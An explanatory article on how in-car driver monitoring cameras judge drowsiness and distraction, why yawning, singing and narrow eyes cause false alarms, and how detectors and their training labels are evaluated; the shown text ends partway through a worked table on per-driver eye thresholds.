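# Why cars misread yawning, drowsiness and impairment: failures of driver monitoring and self-driving perception

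## How a car judges whether its driver is fit to drive

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is awake and attentive. It is usually built around an infrared camera that faces the driver. Carmakers sold the first versions in the late 2000s. European Union law now requires new cars to warn drowsy drivers and, since July 2026, distracted ones too, according to the timetable in *Status of Driver State Monitoring Technologies and Validation Methods* (Deans, Guy and colleagues, 2025), a review for a British government agency.

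Driver monitoring systems wrongly warn some drivers because they yawned, sang or have narrow eyes, and fail to warn others who fall asleep or drive drunk. Self-driving cars make related errors when recognising pedestrians and others on the road. Many of the errors inside the car happen because the camera records a face, and the software has to infer the driver's state from it.

### Watching the road and watching the driver

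A modern car uses outward-facing cameras and radar, and in some cars laser scanners, to locate lanes, vehicles and pedestrians. A separate driver monitoring camera faces the driver, typically from the steering column or the instrument cluster. This camera's importance varies with how much of the driving the car does.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the human drives, with at most warnings and brief help such as emergency braking. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed. At Level 2 it controls both, but the driver must constantly watch the road. From Level 3 upward an automated driving system drives without supervision within set conditions. A Level 3 driver may watch a film but must take over when alerted, for instance within ten seconds. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe stop if nobody responds, and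 a Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. In *Survey and synthesis of state of the art in driver monitoring*, Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021) match monitoring to these levels, with continuous monitoring at Levels 0 to 2, a check that the driver could take over at Level 3, and no monitoring at Level 5.

Partial automation relies most on the driver-facing camera, because the driver has little to do yet is the only backup for anything the outward sensors miss. Early Level 2 cars monitored the driver by measuring force on the steering wheel, but some people defeated the check by hanging weights on the wheel. Even when a driver is holding the wheel, that doesn't show they are watching the road. GM's Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, which allow hands-free driving on mapped highways, instead use a camera to track the driver's head and gaze. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, Drive Pilot,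 will not engage unless its camera can find the driver's head and both eyes.

An older method needs no view of the driver. Volvo's Driver Alert Control, from 2007, used a forward-facing camera to check how steadily the car kept its lane. Mercedes-Benz followed in 2009 with Attention Assist, which analyses steering along with more than 70 other quantities, including crosswinds and road smoothness. The reasoning is that a drowsy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large ones, because the car drifts before the driver notices and jerks the wheel back. Engineers usually measure this drift by the standard deviation of lane position, which is how much the car's position varies around its average place in the lane.

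This method works through sunglasses and costs little, but Deans and colleagues rate it less accurate than a camera aimed at the driver's face. It generally needs open-road speeds, and side winds or bumpy surfaces can distort its readings. It doesn't work when a Level 2 system is steering, because the software keeps the car in its lane even if the driver is asleep. Halin and colleagues point out that speed also stops being evidence of the driver's condition once adaptive cruise control regulates it.

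### From one video frame to a warning

A small lamp beside the driver-monitoring camera lights the driver's face with infrared light, which the driver cannot see. The camera records a grey image that looks much the same at midnight as at noon.

The software first searches this image for a face, which can go wrong in many ways. Mazda warns in *Driver Monitoring Camera*, a page of an owner's manual, that its system may not work normally if the driver wears glasses, a low hat or a face mask, if the setting sun shines straight in, or if a passenger leans forward and puts a second face in view.

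After finding a face, a typical system marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes, the edges of the lids and the outline of the lips. It divides the height of the eye opening by its width (the eye aspect ratio) to measure how far the eye is open. The same ratio for the mouth (the mouth aspect ratio) rises during a yawn. The system works out the direction of the head from the arrangement of the points, and the direction of gaze partly from the position of the pupil. Instead of using these ratios, some systems have a neural network learn its own features from the pixels.

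A single frame cannot distinguish a blink from the start of sleep, so the software has to combine measurements over time. Brown, Schwarz and colleagues (2026, first published in 2022) used a different time window for each problem in *NHTSA's DrIIVE Program* (NHTSA is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle safety regulator). Their distraction detector used one-second pieces of data, their drowsiness detector a rolling minute updated every six seconds, and their alcohol detector a rolling five minutes.

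Longer time windows smooth out momentary fluctuations, but their estimates lag behind the driver's current state. An estimate over the past minute roughly describes the driver's state thirty seconds ago, while a car at 100 km/h can leave its lane in about two seconds. For this reason, one system in the survey by Halin and colleagues runs four windows of different lengths in parallel, using the short ones to respond quickly and the long ones for accuracy.

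The last steps turn the accumulated measurements into a score and compare it with a threshold. For example, another system in the same survey combines five minutes of data on blinks, gaze, head position and facial expression with lane position from a second camera, then searches a labelled collection for the most similar stretches of driving. If those stretches came mostly from drowsy drivers, it classes this driver as drowsy. It also gives extra weight to the driver's own past data.

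When the score passes the threshold, the car warns the driver. According to Transport Canada's *Driver monitoring*, the warning is usually a coffee-cup symbol and a chime, followed by a vibrating seat or a pulse of the brakes if the driver does not react.

### PERCLOS, the standard measure of closing eyes

The best-known of the accumulated measures is PERCLOS, the share of a time window during which the eyelids cover at least 80 per cent of the pupil. Suppose a camera takes 1,800 frames in a minute, or 30 a second, and the lids cover that much of the pupil in 270 of them. PERCLOS for that minute is 270 ÷ 1,800, or 15 per cent, which is nine seconds of closed or nearly closed eyes. Ordinary blinks add little, since 15 blinks in a minute that each cover the pupil for a tenth of a second come to 2.5 per cent.

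*PERCLOS*, a 1998 brief from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes the study that made the measure's reputation. Fourteen men stayed awake for 42 hours. Every two hours they spent 20 minutes pressing a button whenever a light came on, and the researchers counted lapses, the times a man failed to respond promptly. Of six technologies, including brain-wave and blink monitors, PERCLOS tracked the lapses best. For the ten men whose video was usable, the correlation between PERCLOS and lapses ranged from 0.67 to 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect match.

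That is strong evidence for the sign but rather weak evidence for any product. Trained people scored the eyelids from video, so the experiment did not test whether software could score them in a moving car. Glare also spoiled the recordings of the other four men, and the match was poorer minute by minute than over 20-minute sessions.

PERCLOS averages eye closure over time, so it can't distinguish many short closures from one long one. In one minute, thirty slow droops of 0.3 seconds and a single nine-second sleep both give 15 per cent, but at 100 km/h the car travels 250 metres during the single sleep. Many systems therefore also time each closure separately.

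### Four states and the signs they share

The driver states a car might look for overlap, and researchers use the terms for them loosely. Impairment, the broadest term, means reduced fitness to drive from any cause.

Drowsiness is the state between waking and sleep in which attention and reactions fail. Fatigue is tiredness after long physical or mental effort. Halin and colleagues distinguish the two by their remedies, since a break can relieve fatigue but drowsiness calls for sleep. They say a person can have either one without the other, though the outward signs are mostly the same. Many sources, including Deans and colleagues, call both "fatigue".

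Drivers are distracted when their attention shifts from driving to something else. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2023), a notice that opened work on a possible new safety rule, divides distraction into visual (eyes off the road), manual (a hand off the wheel) and cognitive (mind off driving). Alcohol impairment is the loss of driving skill caused by drinking. Most US states set the legal limit at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre, but some visual skills decline from about 0.02, so a driver can be impaired while under the limit. Regular drinkers may show less effect at the same concentration.

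The regulator says drowsiness "cannot be measured directly". Electrodes on the scalp come closest, but they are impractical for everyday driving. Drowsiness also leaves no physical trace after a crash, which is partly why estimates of the toll vary so much. Brown and colleagues cite an official count that ties drowsy drivers to 1.6 per cent of US road deaths in 2021, and a separate analysis of earlier crashes that estimated drowsiness was involved in 21 per cent of the fatal ones.

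The camera works from visible signs, and a sign can have several causes. A driver's eyes may narrow because of sleepiness, low sun or laughter. A driver whose gaze drops may be nodding off or reading a text message. A driver can also be distracted without looking away, because someone lost in thought can stare straight at the road and miss what is on it, and no measure of gaze will detect that.

Brown and colleagues used driving simulator recordings to measure how often a drowsiness detector mistakes distraction for drowsiness. The detector had been trained to identify drowsiness mainly from the way people drove. They ran it on daytime recordings of people reading messages and searching through song lists, and assumed that none of these people was drowsy. The detector correctly classified only 38 per cent of the cases as not drowsy. Adding the time of day as an input reduced the false alarms,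 but only because the distracted drivers had all driven in daylight, so it would not help with drivers who are distracted at night.

### Moving the threshold

A false alarm, or false positive, is a warning or intervention when the driver is fit to drive. A missed detection, or false negative, is a failure to warn when the driver is drowsy, asleep or drunk. Any system that compares a score with a threshold can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but it will then make more of the other kind.

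In an example with ten imaginary drivers, five are alert, with PERCLOS values of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 14 per cent, and five are drowsy, with values of 7, 12, 18, 25 and 33 per cent. The alert driver at 14 per cent may be squinting into the sun.

| Warn when PERCLOS reaches | False alarms among 5 alert drivers | Missed detections among 5 drowsy drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 per cent | 2 | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 1 | 1 |
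| 15 per cent | 0 | 2 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because the squinting driver scores higher than two of the drowsy ones. Only a better measure, one that pulls the two groups apart, reduces both errors together. Researchers grade a measure across every possible threshold by asking how often a drowsy case outscores an alert one. Here that happens in 22 of the 25 possible pairings, or 0.88. A perfect detector gets 1 and a coin toss 0.5. (The usual name for this figure is the area under the ROC curve.)

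On that scale, Brown and colleagues' simulator detector scored 0.64 when it applied the same standard to every driver. Adjusting the measurements to each driver's own normal raised the score to 0.83, because much of what had looked like drowsiness was just variation between people. Adding head position raised it to 0.89.

The RVS-350, an add-on unit that Deans and colleagues describe, sounds an alarm when the driver's eyes have been shut for two seconds. If the driver was talking or moving a lot just beforehand, it waits four to seven seconds instead. This should spare lively talkers some false alarms, but a driver who dozes off mid-conversation at 100 km/h could travel up to about 190 metres before the alarm sounds.

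### Who decides that a driver was drowsy

This counting requires knowing which drivers were drowsy. Ground truth is the label that developers treat as correct when they train or test a detector. A blood test can supply it for alcohol, but for drowsiness it is often the driver's own rating on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS).

Åkerstedt (2024) recalls in *A life of research on everyday sleep(iness)* that he and his colleagues wanted the top step of the scale, 9, to be one that anyone would recognise, when a person is fighting sleep and unable to stay awake. Step 1 is extremely alert, and 5 is neither alert nor sleepy. Steps 7 and 8 matter most for driving. *Auditive beta stimulation as a countermeasure against driver fatigue* describes a driver at 7 as sleepy but needing no effort to stay alert, and a driver at 8 as needing some effort.

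The upper steps of the scale correspond to danger. In tests on real roads that Åkerstedt describes, drivers who rated themselves 9 had a 25 per cent risk of crossing the lane markings within five minutes. He considers self-ratings by far the most sensitive indicator of failing performance, ahead of brain waves and eye movements.

*Drowsiness Metrics and Thresholds* (2026), from the National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence, found that 61 drivers on the road tended to rate themselves sleepier than the researchers beside them did. Tested against several definitions of drowsiness, the drivers' ratings had hit rates of 64 to 74 per cent and false alarm rates of 22 to 32 per cent. The choice of drivers may partly explain why these results are less reassuring than Åkerstedt's. They were normally rested and on undemanding drives, whereas much of Åkerstedt's evidence comes from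 people driving in the small hours, when sleepiness is hard to mistake. Whatever the reason, a detector trained on KSS ratings also learns their errors, and testing it against the same ratings will not reveal them.

Even if the labels were perfect, distribution shift would remain a problem. This is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. For example, a system trained on volunteers in a simulator may have to assess an unfamiliar driver wearing sunglasses at dusk.

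## Yawning: when an open mouth counts as fatigue

In May 2023 a hacker called Green, who searches Tesla's software for unannounced features, found code that counted drivers' yawns and blinks. According to Electrek's *Tesla starts monitoring drivers for yawns and eye blinking*, the software also seemed to track how well the driver stayed centred in the lane and how often the lane-keeping system had recently warned or corrected them. Green could not find out what Tesla planned to do with the counts, or how many yawns would be too many.

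The feature appeared that October as Driver Drowsiness Warning. Drive Tesla Canada reported in *Tesla launches new ‘Driver Drowsiness Warning’ system to improve road safety* that the British Model 3 manual included it but the American and Canadian manuals did not. Morris (2023) wrote in *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* that a cabin camera looks for signs such as yawns and rapid blinks, and that the car combines these signs with how the person is driving. The warning worked only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and with Tesla's Autopilot switched off.

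The current European manual page, Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, keeps the speed and time conditions and requires "Self-Driving" to be off. The car sounds an alert and suggests a rest. Drivers can turn the warning off, but it comes back on with the next drive. According to Electrek, the manual at launch said the system monitored "driver facial characteristics". It now says "driver attentiveness" and doesn't mention yawns or blinks. Most of the causes of failure it lists, such as bad weather and worn lane markings, affect the view of the road. This suggests that the system relies heavily on lane position, though that is a guess.

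Tesla has not published error rates or disclosed how much weight a yawn carries, how many yawns matter over what period, or whether yawning alone can trigger the warning. The current software may not count yawns at all.

In September 2025, some Teslas began responding to signs of drowsiness by suggesting that the driver turn on Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system that requires the driver to stay attentive. EVMagz quotes one message as "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) reported experts' objections that drivers could use the feature unsafely, and videos show people asleep in Teslas with the system running. If the conditions in the European manual apply to these cars, turning on Full Self-Driving also turns off the drowsiness warning, so the driver has to rely on the car's other checks for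 inattention.

### What a yawn indicates

Sleepiness makes people yawn. *The functional relationship between yawning and vigilance* (2007) reports brain wave recordings from people with excessive sleepiness who were trying to stay awake in a quiet, dark room. Slow delta waves, which grow stronger the longer a person has been awake, were stronger before and after yawns than around ordinary body movements. *Clinical Significance of Yawning in Disorders of Consciousness and Vigilance* (Guggisberg and Hess, 2014) adds that people yawn more often when they feel drowsier.

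But yawning is most common in the hour after getting up as well as the hour before bed, according to *Yawning as Therapy* (Espie, 2025), a review by a sleep researcher at Oxford. Someone who gets up at seven and drives to work at half past is likely to yawn on the way, however well they slept.

Some yawns have little to do with sleep. *Interspecific Contagious Yawning in Humans* notes that yawning can be a sign of stress, and that people also yawn when they see, hear or think about someone else yawning. A tired passenger can therefore set off a yawn in a rested driver. Espie adds that SSRIs, a common class of antidepressants, can cause yawning, usually without sleepiness.

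The evidence is mixed on the common belief that yawning wakes people up. Some experiments that Espie reviews found a brief rise in heart rate or in the skin's electrical response. In the 2007 brain-wave study, however, subjects looked slightly less alert after yawning, while simple body movements seemed to rouse them a little. One proposed explanation is that yawns raise alertness mainly in people who are already up and active, not in people close to sleep.

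This disagreement has led to contradictory advice for drivers. The US National Safety Council lists frequent yawning as a sign that someone is too tired to drive. Optalert, which makes drowsiness detectors, argues in *Yawning is a poor indicator of drowsiness* that people who yawn on a dull stretch of road are "actively maintaining vigilance" and pose no safety risk. The brain-wave recordings fit the Council's advice better, at least for people who are short of sleep.

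Nobody seems to have properly measured how often drowsy people fail to yawn. Espie found no mention of yawning in the large literature on the standard laboratory test of vigilance. A leading researcher in that field told Espie that his own team notices yawns informally but does not systematically record them.

The best available hint comes from a driving simulator study, *Analysis of yawning behaviour in spontaneous expressions of drowsy drivers* (Jie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2018), in which twelve volunteers drove for 90 minutes after 24 hours without sleep or caffeine, and for another 90 minutes when rested. They yawned 123 times in total, for 6.28 seconds on average, and significantly more when short of sleep. Even if all 123 yawns had occurred during the 18 hours of sleep-deprived driving, the drivers would have yawned only about once every nine minutes. A system that checked for fatigue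 using one minute of video at a time would usually have had no yawn to detect.

Yawns may be even rarer just before a driver falls asleep. In *Drowsy Driver Detection Through Facial Movement Analysis*, Vural, Cetin and colleagues (2007) had four people play a driving game for three hours from midnight. The players repeatedly fell asleep and crashed. Software compared their faces in the last minute before each sleep or crash with their faces early in the session. Eye closure distinguished the two periods best, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The players' jaws dropped less often in the final minute, so the researchers concluded that people yawn less just before falling asleep.

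That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data. There were only four players, and a wide stretch of the mouth, which is also part of yawning, became slightly more common. People also drop their jaws when they talk, and the players may have talked less as the night went on. A study of 60 patients that Espie describes supports the more cautious point that eyelids are a better indicator of sleepiness than mouths. Yawning was common among these patients, but closing eyelids were the most frequent sign in the sleepiest.

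### From an open mouth to a reported yawn

To recognise a yawn, many detectors start from the mouth aspect ratio, which is the height of the mouth opening divided by its width. A mouth 50 mm wide has a ratio of 0.2 when it opens by 10 mm and 0.7 when it opens by 35 mm. Moving closer to the camera doesn't change the ratio, because it enlarges both measurements equally. Turning the head to the side makes the mouth look narrower, which raises the ratio. At 40 degrees to the camera, a 50 mm mouth looks about 38 mm wide, so the ratio for a 20 mm opening rises from 0.40 to 0.52.

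Jie and colleagues describe a rule, published by Wang and Shi in 2005, that reports a yawn when the ratio exceeds 0.5 in more than 20 frames of video at 30 frames a second. Twenty frames last two thirds of a second. A driver who sings a wide-open "ah" for one second fills 30 frames, so the rule reports a yawn.

Ordinary talk is less of a problem, because a syllable might open the mouth for a fifth of a second, or six frames. But this depends on whether the frames must be consecutive, which is unclear from the description. If the count restarts each time the mouth closes, speech will rarely reach 21 frames. If the software adds up frames over several seconds, four wide syllables make 24 and count as a yawn.

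Laughter pulls the corners of the mouth apart, which lowers the ratio. If the mouth is stretched to 60 mm wide, an opening of 25 mm gives a ratio of 0.42, which does not count as a yawn. A bigger laugh that opens the mouth by 35 mm gives 0.58, which does count if it lasts long enough. A hand over the mouth is likely to cause the opposite error, a missed yawn, because the software cannot measure covered lips.

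The obvious remedy is to require the mouth to stay open longer before counting a yawn. *Fatigue Driving Detection Method Based on Combination of BP Neural Network* (2022) notes that a yawn usually lasts about six seconds, while talking and laughing open the mouth only briefly. *LDIE-FDNet* (2026) sets the minimum at three seconds. The table applies both minimum times to imaginary drivers, keeping the threshold at 0.5.

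| What the driver does | Time with ratio above 0.5 | Minimum of two thirds of a second | Minimum of three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yawns with mouth uncovered | 4 seconds | Yawn reported | Yawn reported |
| Yawns briefly | 2 seconds | Yawn reported | Yawn missed |
| Sings a short open vowel | 1 second | False yawn | Nothing reported |
| Sings a long open note | 4 seconds | False yawn | False yawn |
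| Laughs loudly | 1.5 seconds | False yawn | Nothing reported |
| Yawns behind a hand | Cannot be measured | Yawn missed | Yawn missed |

The longer wait removes most of the false yawns but also some real ones. It doesn't filter out the long note, and *LDIE-FDNet* classes the driver as fatigued after a single mouth opening of more than three seconds.

Timing cannot always distinguish a yawn, because several other facial actions deform the mouth in the same way, as Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) observe in *Driver Yawning Detection Based on Subtle Facial Action Recognition*. Some researchers therefore look at more of the face. *Monitoring Viewer Attention During Online Ads* (2025), which aims to detect bored or sleepy viewers, feeds a classifier both the mouth aspect ratio and measurements of other facial movements.

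Jie and colleagues trained a classifier on the appearance of the eyes and brows as well as the mouth, because a yawn wrinkles the skin between the eyebrows even when a hand hides the lips. They trained it on eleven volunteers and tested it on the twelfth, repeating this until each volunteer had been tested, and it was right about 94.6 per cent of the time.

That is a good result on unfamiliar faces, but the test left out some of the hardest cases. The researchers discarded frames in which the hand covered so much of the face that the tracking software lost it. They also chose the frames so that roughly half showed yawns, whereas the 123 yawns took up less than one per cent of the volunteers' driving time.

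### What YawDD's labels got wrong

Many yawn detectors are trained on YawDD, a public collection of driver videos from 2014, filmed from two camera positions. *YawDD+*, a relabelled version by Mujtaba, Radchenko and colleagues (2025), describes the original videos, in which the drivers acted the yawns. A dashboard camera recorded 29 videos, one per driver, and each includes silent driving, conversation and yawning. Another 322 videos, filmed from the rear-view mirror's position, each show normal driving, talking or singing, or yawning.

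The original labels for the mirror videos apply to a whole video, although a yawn fills only part of it. In one "yawning" video of 387 frames, a woman yawns in 93. When a network is trained on single frames that each carry their video's label, the other 294 frames, about three quarters of the video, are wrongly labeled as yawns.

Mujtaba and colleagues relabelled the collection frame by frame. They first trained a small network to tell open mouths from closed ones. They used its label when it was more than 95 per cent confident, and people checked the remaining frames on a screen that showed 64 at a time. About 80 per cent of the automatic labels were correct. Because this network could only distinguish open mouths from closed ones, the human checkers had to catch any open-mouthed singer it had labelled as yawning.

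A network trained on the new labels classified 99.34 per cent of frames correctly, compared with about 93 to 97 per cent for earlier systems trained on the old labels. The researchers credit the new labels with a gain of up to six percentage points.

The size of that gain is open to doubt because the earlier scores came from other researchers' networks and tests. Isolating the effect of the labels would require training the same network on both sets and testing it on the same frames, and the paper reports no such comparison.

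The test was also easy, because the researchers pooled the frames, shuffled them and held back a fifth for testing. A frame from the middle of a video has two immediate neighbours, and the chance that both were also held back is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. For the other 96 per cent of such frames, the network had trained on an almost identical picture of the same person taken a fraction of a second earlier or later.

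Accuracy overstates performance here, too. By the paper's main count, 264,350 of the 287,225 frames show no yawn, so a program that always answered "no yawn" would score 92 per cent. The paper's introduction gives different totals, with 124,201 yawning frames. The new labels are surely better than the old ones, but how much they would help in a car is unknown.

Scores on YawDD also depend on which behaviours the test includes. *LiteFat* (Ren, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported 99.5 per cent accuracy at telling yawning from normal driving in clips of up to five seconds. That test left out clips of people talking, and accuracy fell to 97.7 per cent when the researchers added them as a third class. The model could still tell yawns from the other two classes almost perfectly, which suggests that most of the extra errors were confusions between talking and normal driving. Real singing and laughter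 in traffic may be harder to tell from yawning than the talking clips were.

### Labels for look-alikes, and a one-second wait

A detector with only two classes, "yawning" and "normal", must label every other behaviour as one of them. Ahsani and Khalaj (2025), in *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware*, used 17 classes, including yawning, closed eyes, phone use, eating, drinking and smoking. Some classes exist mainly to identify harmless actions that resemble dangerous ones. For instance, a driver touching their hair can look like one holding a phone, so "makeup or hand on hair" is a separate class. Using the control panel also has its own class because it resembles texting.

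The system uses one ordinary colour camera. For each frame, the network gives every class a probability. The car raises an alert only if one class stays at or above 0.75 for 20 frames in a row, or about a second at 20 frames a second. If the probability of yawning dips to 0.74 in the fifteenth frame, the count starts again. After an alert, the system pauses so that one long yawn does not set off several.

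Ahsani and Khalaj used about 800,000 labelled images and tested the system on drivers and vehicles that were not in the training set, which is much more demanding than testing on shuffled frames. They then removed each of their two measures in turn. The middle column of the table shows the F1 score, averaged equally over the 17 classes. F1 falls when the system misses cases or reports false ones, and a perfect system scores 1.

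| Version of the system | Average F1 score | False alerts per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| Look-alike classes only | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| One-second wait only | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.82 | 0.30 |

The wait alone cut false alerts by about 70 per cent, more than the look-alike classes did, though the classes improved recognition more. Even so, 0.30 false alerts a minute is 18 an hour, which few drivers would tolerate. That figure covers all the behaviours, and the study reports no separate result for yawning. It also doesn't report how many real events the stricter rule missed or how much the rule delayed alerts, although the study lists delay among the things to measure.

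The benefit for singers is uncertain because none of the 17 classes covers singing or laughing. The network has to assign a singing driver to another class, perhaps normal driving, talking to passengers or yawning. If that class is yawning, a note held for a little over a second is enough to trigger an alert. A class for singing would be a natural addition, but someone would have to collect and label many examples of people singing at the wheel.

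### When the yawn is real

Even a detector that recognised every yawn and never mistook singing for yawning would raise false alarms, because drivers who are fit to drive sometimes yawn. It would also miss drowsy drivers who do not yawn.

Combining yawns with other signs should help, but the signs have to be independent. Eye closure is only partly independent of yawning, because people tend to close their eyes as they yawn. Four seconds of closed eyes during a yawn adds nearly seven percentage points to PERCLOS for that minute. A system that adds a yawn score to an eye-closure score would count the yawn twice. Lane position is a better check, since a yawn does not by itself move the car sideways.

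Training labels can hide the problem. *In-the-wild Drowsiness Detection from Facial Expressions* (2020) used annotators who judged drivers' drowsiness from video, following guidelines that listed repeated yawning as a sign. The drivers had rated their own sleepiness on the Karolinska scale for fewer than half of the sessions. A detector trained and tested on such labels will seem to confirm that yawning means drowsiness, because the annotators had assumed it. To find out whether yawns help detect drowsiness, researchers would need to compare them with something other than the face, such as brain waves, lane departures or the drivers' own ratings.

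Optalert thinks that cars should ignore yawns altogether. It claims that alarms will teach drivers to suppress their yawns, making them more likely to crash because they lose a way of staying awake. The company cites no study of drivers who learned to suppress yawns. Its claim about crashes also assumes that yawning rouses people, an effect the 2007 brain-wave study did not find. Its simpler warning, that drivers will switch off a system that sounds an alarm whenever they open their mouths wide, is more plausible.

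## Narrow eyes read as sleep, and detectors that serve some drivers worse

Eye closure is a better guide to sleepiness than yawning, but software can only measure it by comparison with how the driver's eyes look when open. On 25 July 2022 the Chinese blogger DerekTLM complained on the social network Weibo that his XPeng car kept misreading his eyes. "I really just have small eyes, not fallen asleep while driving," he wrote, as translated by the Chinese electric car news site CnEVPost.

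He had been using Navigation Guided Pilot, XPeng's driver-assistance feature. XPeng gives each owner 100 "Smart Driving Points", deducts some for risky behaviour and restores the full 100 every twelve months. Owners who fall to zero have to retake a safety test. DerekTLM's screenshot showed that he lost two points for "prolonged distraction" and one for "frequent distraction" on 26 June, and another point on 24 July.

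The driver was losing points for the shape of his face, and he asked whether people with small eyes didn't deserve to use the system. He lost four points in four weeks, though, and at that rate, about 50 a year, he would never have reached zero. None of the reports says that XPeng shut him out of the feature.

XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, replied about two hours later and named an employee to follow up, according to the Chinese news site Shine. The company added on its official account that its self-driving team had received the request. The reports from that week don't mention a fix.

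Chang Yan, a car blogger with about 1.2 million followers, shared the post and said that the monitoring system in every car he had bought had failed to recognise his eyes. Yicai Global reported that he had the problem in cars from General Motors, Nio and Voyah, and that the Voyah blew cold air at his face in winter to keep him awake. According to Carscoops, the General Motors problem dates from 2018, when Chang tried Super Cruise in the United States. Notebookcheck's *Small-eyed electric car drivers suffer safety score deductions* reports that Nio, which made the car he owned at the time, formed a working group.

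Chang blamed software designed around European and American faces. That might explain Super Cruise's errors, but XPeng, Nio and Voyah are Chinese companies, so it would explain their cars' errors only if they had bought or trained their software elsewhere. Carscoops's claim that the systems struggle to read Asian faces is too broad. Chang called himself "a corner case with hell difficulty", and a detector could work for most Chinese drivers while failing those whose eyes open least.

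It's also unclear which measurement failed in DerekTLM's car. XPeng deducted the points for distraction, not sleep. The software may have classified his eyes as closed, or it may have detected too little of his pupils to estimate where he was looking. Gaze software also gives uneven results across ethnic groups. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) compared several gaze models and found the largest disparities between Caucasian and African American faces. All but one of the models also showed bias between Asian and Caucasian faces. Differences between men and women were generally smaller.

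### A Xiaomi in 2025 and a Lexus in 2026

On 18 June 2025, Mr Li was driving his sister's Xiaomi SU7 Max in Zhejiang province when the car repeatedly alerted him to focus on driving. He said he sometimes got more than 20 alerts in one trip, according to MustShareNews' *AI mistakenly flags man in China for driving while fatigued*. The alarm stopped when he forced his eyes wide open and started again when he relaxed them. His sister did not have this problem in the same car.

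This is better evidence than the XPeng complaint because it compares two people in one car, and one person with his eyes in two positions. It still depends on Li's own account and a video. He suspected sunlight played a part, and his sister may sit at a different height or drive at other times of day.

Xiaomi's customer service called the alerts a normal response and said drivers could switch the feature off, though it advised against doing so. The drivers who get the most false alarms therefore have the strongest reason to switch it off, and they would then get no warning when they really are sleepy.

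According to the technology site ITC.ua, people commenting on Li's video named other Chinese makes with the same fault. The site also reports an error rate as high as 60 per cent in China, but doesn't say what was counted or who counted it, so the figure is best ignored.

The evidence for the Lexus story is even weaker. A social media post of 31 August 2026 said that an Asian man had borrowed a car from Lexus and that its camera registered his open eyes as closed. *You Can't Help but Laugh* (Vespa, 2026) repeats the story along with a passage in which Yahoo Autos concedes that nobody can independently verify it. Yahoo Autos blames a fixed cut-off for eye opening, but bases this on general research into driver monitoring, not on anything known about Lexus's software.

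Such warnings may also have causes other than eye shape. In *Drivers eyes closed warning*, a thread on a Lexus owners' forum, ZERO5RX330 (2025), who is six foot five, wrote that his new RX repeatedly reported closed eyes until he leaned forward. His position relative to the camera evidently mattered, but something else must have changed too, because the warnings began only after some weeks of trouble-free driving.

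Owners' manuals describe some of these limitations. Nissan warns that its system may not detect the driver's condition when the driver narrows their eyes, for instance against the sun. A camera that has trouble with squinting is likely to have trouble with eyes that are always that narrow. Kia's *Limitations of Forward Attention Warning* lists thick glasses, heavy eye make-up and false eyelashes, and Mazda includes beards among the things that can hide part of the face.

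### How a fixed cut-off turns open eyes into closed ones

None of these carmakers has published the rule its software uses. The simplest rule in the research literature, a fixed cut-off on the eye aspect ratio, would produce this fault.

The software marks six points on the outline of each eye. Points p1 and p4 are the two corners, p2 and p3 lie on the upper lid, and p6 and p5 lie directly below them on the lower lid. The eye aspect ratio (EAR) is then

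EAR = (distance p2 to p6 + distance p3 to p5) ÷ (2 × distance p1 to p4)

The top line adds two measurements of the eye's height, and the bottom line doubles its width, so the result is the average height divided by the width.

Suppose two wide-awake drivers have eyes 30 mm wide. Driver A's lids are 9.6 mm apart at both measuring points, so A's ratio is (9.6 + 9.6) ÷ (2 × 30), or 0.32. Driver B's lids are 6 mm apart at both points, so B's ratio is (6 + 6) ÷ (2 × 30), or 0.20. If the software counts any eye below 0.22 as closed, it correctly classifies A's eyes as open but classifies B's as always closed, giving B a PERCLOS of 100 per cent from the start of the drive.

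Waiting longer before sounding the alarm filters out blinks because they end in time, but it doesn't help B, whose reading stays below the alarm threshold all day. B can silence the alarm by holding the eyelids just over 0.6 mm further apart, which fits Li's experience of forcing his eyes open.

Lowering the cut-off for everyone would make the software miss drooping eyelids in other drivers. At 0.15 it would correctly classify B's open eyes as open, but A's eyes could be half closed, at 0.16, and still count as open.

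The fault arises when software judges drowsiness by the shape of the whole eye opening instead of by how much of the pupil the lids cover. PERCLOS uses pupil coverage, and a narrow-eyed driver who is looking at the road normally has more than a fifth of the pupil showing. ITC.ua instead blames PERCLOS itself, calling it an American standard that doesn't suit Chinese faces.

The camera's angle also affects the ratio, because an eye seen from well below or above looks flatter but just as wide. If the eye is treated as a flat shape, a view from 30 degrees below reduces its apparent height by about 13 per cent. A driver whose ratio is 0.25 from straight ahead would then measure 0.217, below the 0.22 cut-off. Slouching or moving the seat could therefore turn a correct reading into a false alarm.

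### Comparing drivers with themselves

The usual fix is to divide each reading by the same driver's open-eye value. A's open eyes give 0.32 ÷ 0.32 and B's give 0.20 ÷ 0.20, so both score 1. The software can then count an eye as closed when its reading falls below, say, 75 per cent of that driver's open-eye value. The table continues this example.

| Driver and state of the eyes | EAR | Fixed cut-off of 0.22 | Share of own open-eye value | Personal cut-off of 75 per cent |
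|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, open | 0.32 | Open | 100 per cent | Open |
| A, half closed | 0.16 | Closed | 50 per cent | Closed |
| B, open | 0.20 | Closed (wrong) | 100 per cent | Open |
| B, half closed | 0.10 | Closed | 50 per cent | Closed |

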